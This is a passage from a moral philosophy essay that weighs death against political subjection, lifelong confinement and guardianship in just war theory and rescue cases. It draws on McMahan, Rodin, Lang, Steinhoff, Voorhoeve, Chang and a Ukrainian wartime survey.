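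McMahan divides the harm of killing a soldier into the part to which the soldier is liable and the remainder. The defenders need a separate justification for the remainder, namely that killing him prevents something much worse. Suppose that death harms each soldier by 50 units, that he is liable to 30 of them, and that Argentine rule would harm each of the 1,800 Falkland islanders by 20 (probably far too high a figure). Killing 650 soldiers then leaves 13,000 units to justify and prevents 36,000 units of harm to the islanders. Killing 100,000 soldiers leaves two million units to justify. As an army grows, each soldier also contributes less to the harm the islanders face, so he is liable to less and the remainder grows.

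This calculation adds up the islanders' losses, which pairwise comparison forbids. On these numbers, a single islander's loss of 20 could not justify killing even two soldiers, because their deaths would leave 40 unaccounted for. A war against a mild conqueror can therefore be justified even if each citizen has a much weaker claim than someone who faces death.

Lazar uses the bloodless invasion to challenge the view that the ordinary rules of self-defence also govern war. Wars inevitably kill many people who are not to blame, and under those rules only vital interests can justify killing them. Purely political interests do not seem vital. Lazar's example is a Scottish vote for independence, which would end the United Kingdom's control of Scotland but harm the UK's other citizens far less than being killed or kidnapped would. So either wars against purely political aggression are wrong, or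 something besides the ordinary rules justifies them. Rodin accepts that they are wrong.

*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* instead appeals to goods that belong to a political community as a whole, such as its right to determine its own future. It adds that a state may give some preference to its own institutions, much as a parent may favour her child. Such goods could help justify a war, but they strengthen a citizen's personal claim only if losing them makes her life worse.

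Other philosophers reply that losing self-government in itself harms each individual seriously enough to justify killing. Lang (2024) develops a similar thought in *Against the Odds*. He doubts that he could justifiably kill to get past someone who forcibly stopped him from voting once. But he suggests that a dictatorship that ended elections for good might permanently damage people's self-respect by keeping them under another's domination, and that this could be grave enough to justify deadly resistance. He is less sure when he compares harms directly. He says that death, dismemberment and brutal sexual assault are worth lethal resistance and that the theft of a wallet is not, but he writes "It's hard to say" about permanent political subjugation.

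Even if Lang is right about self-respect, the loss only has to be serious enough to justify killing a wrongdoer, and a year's kidnapping is also that serious. His argument gives a reason to score a year of political subjection below 0.6, but the score would have to be zero for subjection to be as bad as death.

In *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense*, Steinhoff argues that political aggression violates people more deeply than Rodin allows. He compares a pickpocket who runs off with a dollar with a mugger who demands one at gunpoint. The pickpocket takes only property, while the mugger also decides what his victim does with her own body. Steinhoff says the mugger temporarily enslaves her. He concludes that she may use far more force than the dollar alone would justify, because her honour, her control over herself and the legal order are also at stake.

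A mugger wrongs his victim more seriously than a pickpocket does. But if being mugged is a form of slavery, then slavery can last two minutes and leave the victim with an ordinary life. Steinhoff's argument makes it easier to justify killing a mugger or an invader, but it therefore also implies that people may kill to prevent things that are much less bad for them than death.

### When resistance makes an aggressor more violent

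Most invaders will harm people who fight back. Lang argues that this can justify killing them even if political independence alone cannot. Suppose a mugger threatens to kill a man unless he hands over £50. The man may not kill to keep £50, but he may push the mugger away. The mugger will then try to kill him, and the man may then kill him to save his own life. If the man knows all this in advance, Lang thinks he may kill the mugger at once, since he could lose his chance to defend himself by waiting. A country threatened with slaughter unless it submits may likewise fight from the start.

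Lazar objects that this argument would also justify killing to avoid trivial harms. Suppose a man wants to pinch a woman and will overcome whatever resistance she offers. She pinches him to stop him, he tries to punch her, she hits harder, and the fight escalates until only killing him will end it. By the same reasoning, she would have been permitted to kill him at the start to avoid a pinch. Lazar also says the argument is circular when an aggressor uses lethal force only against people who try to kill him. The defender justifies killing him by citing a danger that will arise only if she tries to kill him. That danger can count in her favour only if she was already entitled to create it, which is the point in dispute.

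Rodin thinks the conditional threat is a reason to give in, because resistance will then lead to the deaths of people the war was meant to protect. Steinhoff replies that resistance sometimes removes both dangers, as when a navy sinks the invading ships before they land. He adds that police officers need not hand over a citizen's coin collection just because armed robbers promise to hurt nobody if they get it.

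The outcome of this argument matters little for the comparison with death. In Lang's example, the man kills to save his life, and the £50 only explains how the fight began. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* makes a similar objection to the philosopher Cécile Fabre, who also justifies killing by steps of escalation. If a landowner pushes a trespasser and the trespasser lunges at him with a knife, the landowner may kill in self-defence. Killing him also ends the trespass, but only as a side effect. An argument from escalation can therefore permit a war against a mild ruler without giving any reason to think that life under him is bad.

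Lang also points out that nobody should trust an invader who is willing to kill everyone who resists. If someone says he will move into your house and murder you only if you object, you have good reason to fear what he will do once he lives there. A country that surrenders may lose its army first and its freedom later. If there is a one-in-five chance that political subjection will be harsh bondage from the start, the expected value of D falls from 30 to 22, and the expected loss rises from 20 to 28. Much of what people fight to prevent may be this risk of something worse than political subjection.

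| Case | Loss | May people kill wrongful aggressors to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh bondage | 60 | Yes, on all of these views |
| Lifelong confinement | 40 | Yes, as with kidnapping or indefinite captivity |
| Political subjection | 20 | Rodin: no. McMahan: sometimes. Lazar: not under the ordinary rules of self-defence. Lang and Steinhoff: often, if the cost in lives is not too high |
| Comfortable guardianship | 5 | Unclear, and it may depend on how far the ruler controls private life |

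McMahan gives an example that bears on the last row. An intruder moves into someone's home indefinitely and tells her how to run her affairs. McMahan finds it plausible that she may kill him if nothing else would stop him. Foreign control of a government is usually easier to bear, because no stranger gives orders in each citizen's home. A guardian who manages people's daily lives is more like the intruder. Killing to avoid guardianship could then be easier to justify than killing to avoid political subjection, even though guardianship is scored as a loss of 5 and political subjection as a loss of 20. Someone might respond that 0.9 a year is far too high a score for guardianship. But the intruder is also fully to blame for what he does to one person, while a conscript contributes a tiny part of what an army does to a nation. This may be enough to explain why killing the intruder seems easier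 to justify.

### Risking death to stay free

McMahan quotes the slogans "Better dead than red" and "Live free or die" as examples of how much people value their country's independence. A person who dies for her freedom seems to give stronger evidence of this than one who kills for it, since she gives up her own life instead of a wrongdoer's. But most people who fight for freedom expect to survive. Like the captive planning an escape, someone facing political subjection gains on average by taking any risk of death below 40 per cent, although subjection would be less than half as bad for her as death. This 40 per cent limit is the same as the limit on q for political subjection, because both are the loss from subjection divided by the loss from death.

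The 40 per cent figure assumes that anyone who survives will be free. Resistance can also fail and leave the survivors in subjection. Let r be the chance that she dies and s the chance that she survives and stays free. With the remaining chance, she lives on as a subject. Resisting is worth s × F + (1 − r − s) × D, while giving in is worth D. Resisting is better on average when:

s × (F − D) > r × D

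For political subjection, the risk of death (r) must therefore be less than two-thirds of the chance of surviving in freedom (s). She should accept a risk of up to about 33 per cent if she has an even chance of surviving in freedom, but no more than about 7 per cent if that chance is one in ten. Under comfortable guardianship, the risk must be less than a ninth of the chance of success, while a captive in lifelong confinement could reasonably accept a risk almost four times her chance of getting free.

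People also accept small risks of death for much smaller goods. Steinhoff points out that road traffic kills about a million people a year, and that most people drive anyway for the convenience. He also imagines 100,000 unconscious patients a year who would each lose a nose, an ear or a finger unless doctors gave them an injection that kills one patient in 10,000. About ten would die every year, but the injection would still be worth the risk for each patient beforehand, even though losing a finger is not as bad as dying.

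A person who accepts certain death for her own sake, by contrast, must think that her remaining life would be worth less than nothing, or at least prefer to be without it. The captives in Equiano's account who jumped from a slave ship, and the prisoners who have chosen execution, came close to this choice, but they faced bondage or harsh imprisonment. Few people seem to have killed themselves only because they had lost a share in government.

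Soldiers' deaths are hard to interpret even when the risk is high. Lang notes that soldiers fight on orders, so some would have preferred surrender. Self-interest rarely explains well why people volunteer. One recruit hardly changes the outcome of a war, so his fighting probably won't affect whether he ends up free or subjected, and he could avoid most of the danger by staying at home. He is more likely to be fighting for his family, his comrades or his country, or because he thinks it is his duty. McMahan observes that many parents would rather die than have their child die. Similarly, a father might give his life to keep his three children free without thinking that his own subjection would be as bad as his death.

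People can also be wrong about what is worth dying for. Rodin mentions widows in India who believed they had a duty to burn themselves on their husbands' funeral pyres. He suspects that people value the state so highly partly because so many have already died for it, and admitting that they died for something less important would be painful. This is a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show that people who die for political freedom are making a similar mistake.

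McMahan adds that how many deaths freedom is worth is a separate question. It might make sense for a small part of a population to die for full independence, but be foolish for half of it to do so. Rodin recalls that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were ready to fight a nuclear war that would have destroyed both societies rather than lose their sovereignty. These statements are weak evidence that either government, let alone its citizens, preferred annihilation to foreign rule. Each government had a strong reason to sound willing, because if the other believed its threat, it might never have to carry it out.

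### What Ukrainians were willing to accept

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Ukraine. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The packages here were strategies for the next three months of the war, and each had five features:

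- **Territory:** Ukraine gives up nothing, Crimea, or Crimea together with the Donetsk and Luhansk regions.
- **Civilian deaths:** about 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000.
- **Military deaths:** about 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000.
- **Risk of a Russian nuclear strike:** none, 5 per cent or 15 per cent.
- **Political outcome:** full autonomy, neutrality without the possibility of joining NATO or the European Union, or a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

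Seventy-nine per cent of respondents opposed every option that led to a Russian-controlled government. The researchers found that respondents rejected political and territorial concessions no matter how much harm resistance would cause. If people had been weighing harms against benefits, more deaths should have mattered less when the outcome was better.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in unoccupied Ukraine between 6 December 2024 and 9 January 2025 (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon 2026, *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*). By then the war had killed roughly 80,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 12,000 civilians. For each of four pairs of strategies, respondents scored both strategies from 1 to 6 and then had to choose one. They entered their answers on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement, which should have made it easier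 to give an unpopular answer.

Half of the respondents saw the original figures. The other half considered a whole year of war, with the same numbers of civilian deaths but 40,000, 80,000 or 160,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of 5, 10 or 45 per cent. These much higher figures made little difference to the results, except that the highest nuclear risk deterred people somewhat more.

Both groups still firmly rejected a Russian-controlled government. Resistance to neutrality and to giving up territory had weakened since 2022, but territorial concessions lowered support for a strategy more than the highest death tolls or the highest nuclear risk did. Ethnic Ukrainians, people less affected by the war and people who trusted the president more were especially opposed to concessions. Dill and colleagues did not find that attitudes had changed more in places with more violence.

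These results show how strongly people object to foreign control, but not that respondents think living under it is as bad as dying. A Russian-controlled government is also a poor match for the standard example of political subjection, in which private life goes on. Respondents knew how Russian forces had treated civilians and had good reason to expect more violence under occupation. Many may have been imagining prison, torture or deportation, which belong with bondage and confinement.

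They were also judging an outcome for the whole country. A person might refuse a Russian-controlled government because of what it would do to her children, to the Ukrainian language or to future generations, even if she expected her own life to be tolerable. She might also think that giving in would reward aggression or betray people who had already died. These would all be good reasons to resist, but we can't use them to measure how much she herself would lose.

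Most of the deaths in the experiment would also have been other people's. Even the worst option, with 24,000 civilian and 160,000 military deaths in a year, would kill less than 0.5 per cent of a country of about 40 million. If everyone faced the same risk, accepting it would be worthwhile on average to avoid losing about three months of free life. On the standard numbers, the loss from comfortable guardianship is twenty times as large. This calculation leaves out injuries, grief and nuclear weapons, and a soldier at the front faces a far higher risk than the average. But it shows that most people could reasonably accept such losses to avoid a government under which their lives would still be well worth living.

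The respondents' indifference to the number of deaths makes it even harder to work out how they compare subjugation and death. If they had accepted a Russian-controlled government above some number of deaths, that number would suggest how many lives they thought freedom was worth. Someone who gives the same answer at 6,000 deaths and at 24,000 has probably decided on principle, without weighing the number of lives lost.

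A survey could come closer to the rescue test by asking about two strangers, only one of whom the respondent can get out of the country. If left behind, one will die in a missile strike, and the other will live safely under a Russian-controlled government for the rest of her life. Someone could refuse to accept that government whatever the consequences and still consistently choose to save the person who would otherwise die.

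## From the size of the harm to the strength of the claim

A rescuer who accepts that Maria would lose 50 by dying and Thomas would lose 40 by being confined for life still has to decide whose claim is stronger. Losing ten good years seems more serious for someone whose life has been wretched than for someone who has already had eighty happy ones, although both lose the same amount. Victims may also disagree with the rescuer about how bad their fates are, and she may not know what sort of captivity Thomas faces.

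### Priority to the worse off

Voorhoeve (2015) argues in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that a person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. Neither factor has absolute priority, so someone moderately well off who could gain a lot may have a stronger claim than someone badly off who could gain only a little. Voorhoeve writes about public health and considers only natural harms and choices whose results are certain. *On Limited Aggregation* states his account in terms of well-being in general, which makes it easier to apply to captives.

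To apply it, we have to decide how to measure how badly off someone would be. One way is to look at her whole life. Suppose that Maria's and Thomas's first 30 years were worth 30 each. Maria's life will then total 30 if she dies now and 80 if she goes free, while Thomas's will total 40 if he spends the rest of it in confinement. Taking the square root of each total gives more weight to gains at the bottom of the scale. Rising from 0 to 10 adds about 3.2 on the new scale, while rising from 70 to 80 adds only 0.6. The weighted losses are:

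- Death: √80 − √30 ≈ 3.47
- Lifelong confinement: √80 − √40 ≈ 2.62

Confinement now counts for about 76 per cent as much as death, instead of 80 per cent.

| Case | Total for the whole life | Loss as a share of death's | The same share with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh bondage | 20 | 1.2 | 1.29 |
| Lifelong confinement | 40 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Political subjection | 60 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Comfortable guardianship | 75 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

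Priority moves every case further from death but doesn't change their order. Maria and Thomas have had equally good lives so far and would have equally good futures in freedom, so whoever loses more ends up with the worse life. Any scale on which a better life scores higher gives the same order.

The order can change if their pasts differ. Suppose Thomas had a miserable childhood and his first 30 years were worth only 5. Confinement would then leave him with a life worth 15 instead of 55, a weighted loss of 3.54. That is slightly more than Maria's 3.47, even though she would lose ten more units of well-being. Political subjection would still be a smaller weighted loss than death, at 1.59, even if his first 30 years had been worth nothing.

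Giving priority to the worse off also makes early death look worse. A newborn who dies has a life worth 0 instead of 80, so her weighted loss is 8.94, more than two and a half times Maria's. Time-relative interests make her death look less bad, because she has so little connection to her future. Anyone who accepts both ideas needs to explain how to combine them.

The square root is only an illustration, and it doesn't work for lives with a negative total, such as a life of harsh bondage from birth. Whether priority should depend on whole lives is also debatable. Thomas will be badly off for 50 years, while Maria will not be badly off on any day after tomorrow if the dead have no level of well-being. Priority based on how people fare from day to day might therefore favour Thomas, but it would also imply, implausibly, that a prisoner about to be shot is better off than his cellmates because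 he has no bad years ahead.

### Which claims count against a life

Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is serious enough to count against a stronger one by imagining himself in the place of the person with the weaker claim, with as much concern for himself as morality allows. A man who will otherwise become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent that instead of saving a stranger's life, though saving the stranger would be admirable, so his claim is serious enough to count. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

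Suppose Thomas owns the only exit permit, and Maria will die unless he gives it to her. It is surely permissible for him to use it himself to escape lifelong confinement, and probably also to escape political subjection. It is less clear that he is permitted to let her die to avoid a comfortable guardianship in which his life would go nearly as well. If all these claims count, then on the weighted figures it takes two people in confinement, three in political subjection or thirteen under guardianship to outweigh one death.

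The test can give odd results when a rescuer has three options. Suppose wards' claims count when the competing claim is against confinement, but not when it is against death. A rescuer who can free either ten prisoners or 200 wards should free the wards. If she then learns that she could save Maria instead, the wards' claims no longer count, so she should free the prisoners, even though Maria dies whichever group is freed. Critics, including Parfit, ask how respect for Maria could require this change when the rescuer will not save her.

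Voorhoeve replies with a case about a spare room. You may keep the room empty instead of taking in an asylum seeker for several months, because housing a stranger would be a real sacrifice. But if an old acquaintance asks to stay and you once promised him that he could, you may no longer keep it empty. You may still give it to the asylum seeker, because that does much more good. The promise rules out keeping the room empty even if you end up housing the asylum seeker instead, and Maria's claim might rule out freeing the wards in the same way. The comparison shows that the pattern is not irrational, but a ward might still wonder why she has to stay captive because of a woman who will die anyway.

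### Whose valuation counts

Suppose two people, Elena and Paul, face the same political subjection. Elena sincerely says she would rather die, while Paul would much rather live. If the strength of a claim depended on the claimant's preferences, Elena's would be stronger than Maria's and Paul's would be much weaker. The rescuer would have to restore Elena's political rights and leave Maria to die.

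*Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) argued that standards based only on people's preferences give strongly counter-intuitive results about whose needs are most urgent. Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. That does not mean other people have as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him get enough to eat. According to Politika, Scanlon had already found game theory frustrating for moral philosophy because its conclusions depended too much on the preferences it started from.

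His later theory uses generic reasons, which are the reasons people have because of their situation, described in general terms. People in political subjection generally have reason to want a say in their laws and protection against officials, and people facing death generally have reason to want to live. By this standard, Elena's stronger feelings about her claim do not by themselves make it stronger than Paul's.

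We need to know why Elena would rather die. She may have devoted her life to politics, so that subjection would leave her idle and miserable for decades. A year of subjection might then be worth 0.1 to her instead of 0.6, which would raise her loss from 20 to 45. Others have good reason to count this larger loss, because her life would go worse. Or she may expect a tolerable life but think it dishonourable to live under a usurper. The rescuer can respect that conviction without counting it as a further loss of well-being. We should examine Paul's attitude in the same way, since people who have never known freedom may expect too little.

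However, *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) points out that generic reasons hold in only some of the cases that a principle covers. A principle that puts life before political freedom may rest on the fact that most people have more to lose by dying. If that is not true of Elena, it is unclear why it should settle her case. Describing her more precisely, as a lifelong campaigner, would help, but with enough detail the generic reason becomes her personal one.

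General principles are easier to follow, and a rescuer with only minutes to act cannot investigate two strangers' values. Institutions also need rules that do not reward exaggeration. These are good reasons to ignore preferences when information is scarce or unreliable, but they are weaker when the rescuer has known both people for years. Scanlon himself found the case for an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular.

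A person's preferences can also release a rescuer from a duty more easily than they can impose one. Elena can give up her own claim, however strong it is, by asking the rescuer to save Maria instead, but she cannot oblige the rescuer to put her before Maria just by wanting freedom more than life.

### The option of suicide

Subjugation might never ground a stronger claim than death if a captive could end a life she found worse than death. She loses 60 if she endures harsh bondage for 50 years. If she could die at once, without pain or fear, she would lose only her free future, which is worth 50, so the option would lower her claim to the level of Maria's, but no further. In the other three cases, the option would not change her loss, because her life would still be worth living.

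Captives in harsh bondage are also the people least likely to be able to end their own lives, because a master who profits from someone's labour has a strong reason to keep her alive. Equiano's slave ship, for example, had nets to stop captives from jumping overboard. If a captive cannot choose death, that option does not limit her loss.

Using an available option may still involve suffering, including fear. Let c be the amount of that suffering. If c is 4, a captive who uses the option loses 54, which is still more than Maria loses. If c is more than 10, it is better for her to stay alive, and she loses the full 60. A captive who has to wait ten years for an opportunity also spends those years in bondage. If her master would punish her family for her death, she has a further reason against it, whatever its effect on her own well-being.

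Even when a captive could easily kill herself, it can be wrong to expect her to do so. She may believe that suicide is a sin, or have children who depend on her. A drowning man could perhaps reach the shore by letting go of his child, but this doesn't weaken his claim to rescue. Similarly, a captive's claim should not be discounted because she refuses to kill herself, particularly when the danger comes from someone who has wronged her.

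### When the kind of captivity is unknown

So far, the rescuer has known which of the four cases Thomas faces. Suppose now that a regime has just taken power and each case is equally likely. His expected loss is the average of the four:

(60 + 40 + 20 + 5) / 4 = 31.25

This is 62.5 per cent of the loss from death, so Maria has the stronger claim. Priority to the worse off lowers the figure to about 62 per cent if we average the four weighted shares, or to about 57 per cent if we instead take the square root of the average total for his life, which is 48.75. The first method bases priority on how badly off he will actually be, and the second bases it on how poor his prospects are now.

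A cautious rescuer might instead judge by the worst possible result and free Thomas, because harsh bondage is worse than death. But this rule ignores probabilities, so it would favour him even if he had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bondage and would otherwise live under comfortable guardianship, while Maria would certainly die. Judged by the average outcome, his claim is stronger only if the chance of bondage is above 50 per cent when the alternative is lifelong confinement, or above about 82 per cent when it is comfortable guardianship.

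Averaging raises a problem when many people each face a small risk. Suppose each of a million people has a separate one-in-10,000 chance of harsh bondage and will otherwise stay free. Each has an expected loss of only 0.006, which seems far too small to count against Maria's life. Yet about a hundred of them will end up in bondage, and each will lose more than Maria. If the rescuer knew their names, she would face about a hundred claims stronger than Maria's. It is hard to accept that these claims disappear because she does not yet know who the victims will be, but it is also hard to say which of the million people could make such a claim today.

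### Whether death and confinement are on a par

On the standard numbers, death and lifelong confinement cannot be on a par, because 50 is more than 40. But a rescuer may doubt that one scale can measure everything at stake. Thomas would keep his mind and perhaps some friendships, but lose his home, his work and any chance of a family. Maria would lose everything at once but would never have to live at another person's command. After weighing these losses, the rescuer might conclude that neither claim is stronger.

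An argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) shows why the claims need not then be equal. Suppose a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy. Adding a thousand dollars to the legal salary makes that career slightly better, but apparently still not better than the philosophical one, so the two careers were not equally good. Likewise, if also denying Thomas newspapers would still not make his claim stronger than Maria's, their claims are not equal.

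Death and permanent disempowerment might be impossible to compare. Chang answers this with a series of small steps. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. If we improve Talentlessi slightly, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single improvement seems big enough to make him incomparable with Mozart. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable too. Similarly, a weekend in a cell is clearly less serious than death, and we can lengthen it one day at a time until it lasts a lifetime, so by the same reasoning lifelong confinement is also comparable with death.

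Chang accepts that many small changes can add up to something new, as repeated pay rises may make a lawyer rich. A longer prison sentence can likewise take away someone's chance to have children. The argument also works only if we can trade the relevant considerations off against each other, so someone who thinks no amount of lost liberty can be weighed against a life would reject it.

A similar series runs from comfortable guardianship to harsh bondage. The value of a captive's year falls from 0.9 to −0.2 in 110 steps of 0.01, each of which makes his food or housing slightly worse. Maria's claim is clearly stronger at the beginning, and the captive's is stronger at the end if bondage really is worse than death. If no step this small can turn the weaker claim into the stronger one, somewhere in the middle there must be a captive whose claim is neither stronger nor weaker than Maria's. The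 two claims cannot be equal, because then making his captivity half a step harsher would make his claim stronger than hers, and making it half a step milder would make it weaker. Those two captivities are one step apart, so a single step would turn the weaker claim into the stronger one, which we assumed it could not do.

A defender of the deprivation account can reject the starting assumption. On that account, both people lose the same thing, good life, so even a tiny difference in how much they lose can make one claim stronger. The assumption is more plausible if living under a ruler and ceasing to exist are bad in different ways. But parity also has an awkward consequence, because the series now has two turning points instead of one. Maria's claim must stop being the stronger at some step, and the captive's must become the stronger at a later one. It is no easier to believe that slightly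 worse food could cause either change.

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang has herself tried to rebut other arguments that proceed by small steps. The most famous is Parfit's, which starts with a population of people with good lives. Each step makes the population larger and the lives worse but still seems to be an improvement, and the last step leaves a vast number of people with lives barely worth living. So an argument can't justify its conclusion just because each step looks harmless.

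### Vagueness and ignorance

It may instead be vague whose claim is stronger. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact point at which captivity becomes as serious as death. It would then be neither true nor false, in the middle of the series, that Maria has the stronger claim. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* argues that this view can explain most of the puzzling features of such comparisons. His *Heaps and Chains* (2014) also objects that the argument about Mozart and Michelangelo exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would prove that one grain of sand makes a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to matter. Chang had replied that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, but Elson thinks this defence fails.

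Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, argues that people can settle a vague question, but not a hard comparison, by decision. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. A rescuer could likewise decide that any captivity worth less than 0.1 a year counts as more serious than death, but Maria could still ask whether Thomas's claim really was stronger than hers. The objection has some force, although the question may seem open because the stakes are high. Chang thinks such questions stay open even when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings.

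Chang's other objection to the vagueness view fits this choice less well. Suppose someone chooses interior design over banking, then gives up design for the same banking job without the bonus. She ends up with a worse job than she could have had. On the vagueness view she has made a mistake, but Chang thinks that people may change direction in this way, and that hard choices give them the freedom to shape their own lives. Now suppose a rescuer sets out to save Maria, turns back for Thomas, and then changes her mind again. The delay costs Maria a year of life and helps nobody. Maria would have good reason to complain, because the rescuer was shaping someone else's life.

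Chang also holds that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. That makes sense for a career, but it would be a poor explanation to give Maria's family. If her claim and Thomas's really are on a par, tossing a coin seems fairer.

Finally, one claim may be stronger even if the rescuer cannot tell which. Chang argues, however, that ignorance cannot explain every hard comparison. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and like neither more, and you would not prefer even a slightly more fragrant tea to the coffee, there seems to be no hidden fact about which you prefer. She adds that a hiring committee can study all the work of two philosophers and have positive evidence that neither is more talented.

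A rescuer is in a much weaker position than the tea drinker or the committee, because nobody can try both fates and compare them, and captives' reports are hard to interpret. So much of her difficulty may come from not knowing how good or bad Thomas's life will be, even if some of it would remain once she knew everything about his days. If she thinks a year of his confinement is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or −0.3, the average is 0.1, which gives a D of 5. On that estimate, she should save Maria. But if she has time to ask someone who has been inside the prison, she should ask first, because the answer could reverse her decision.
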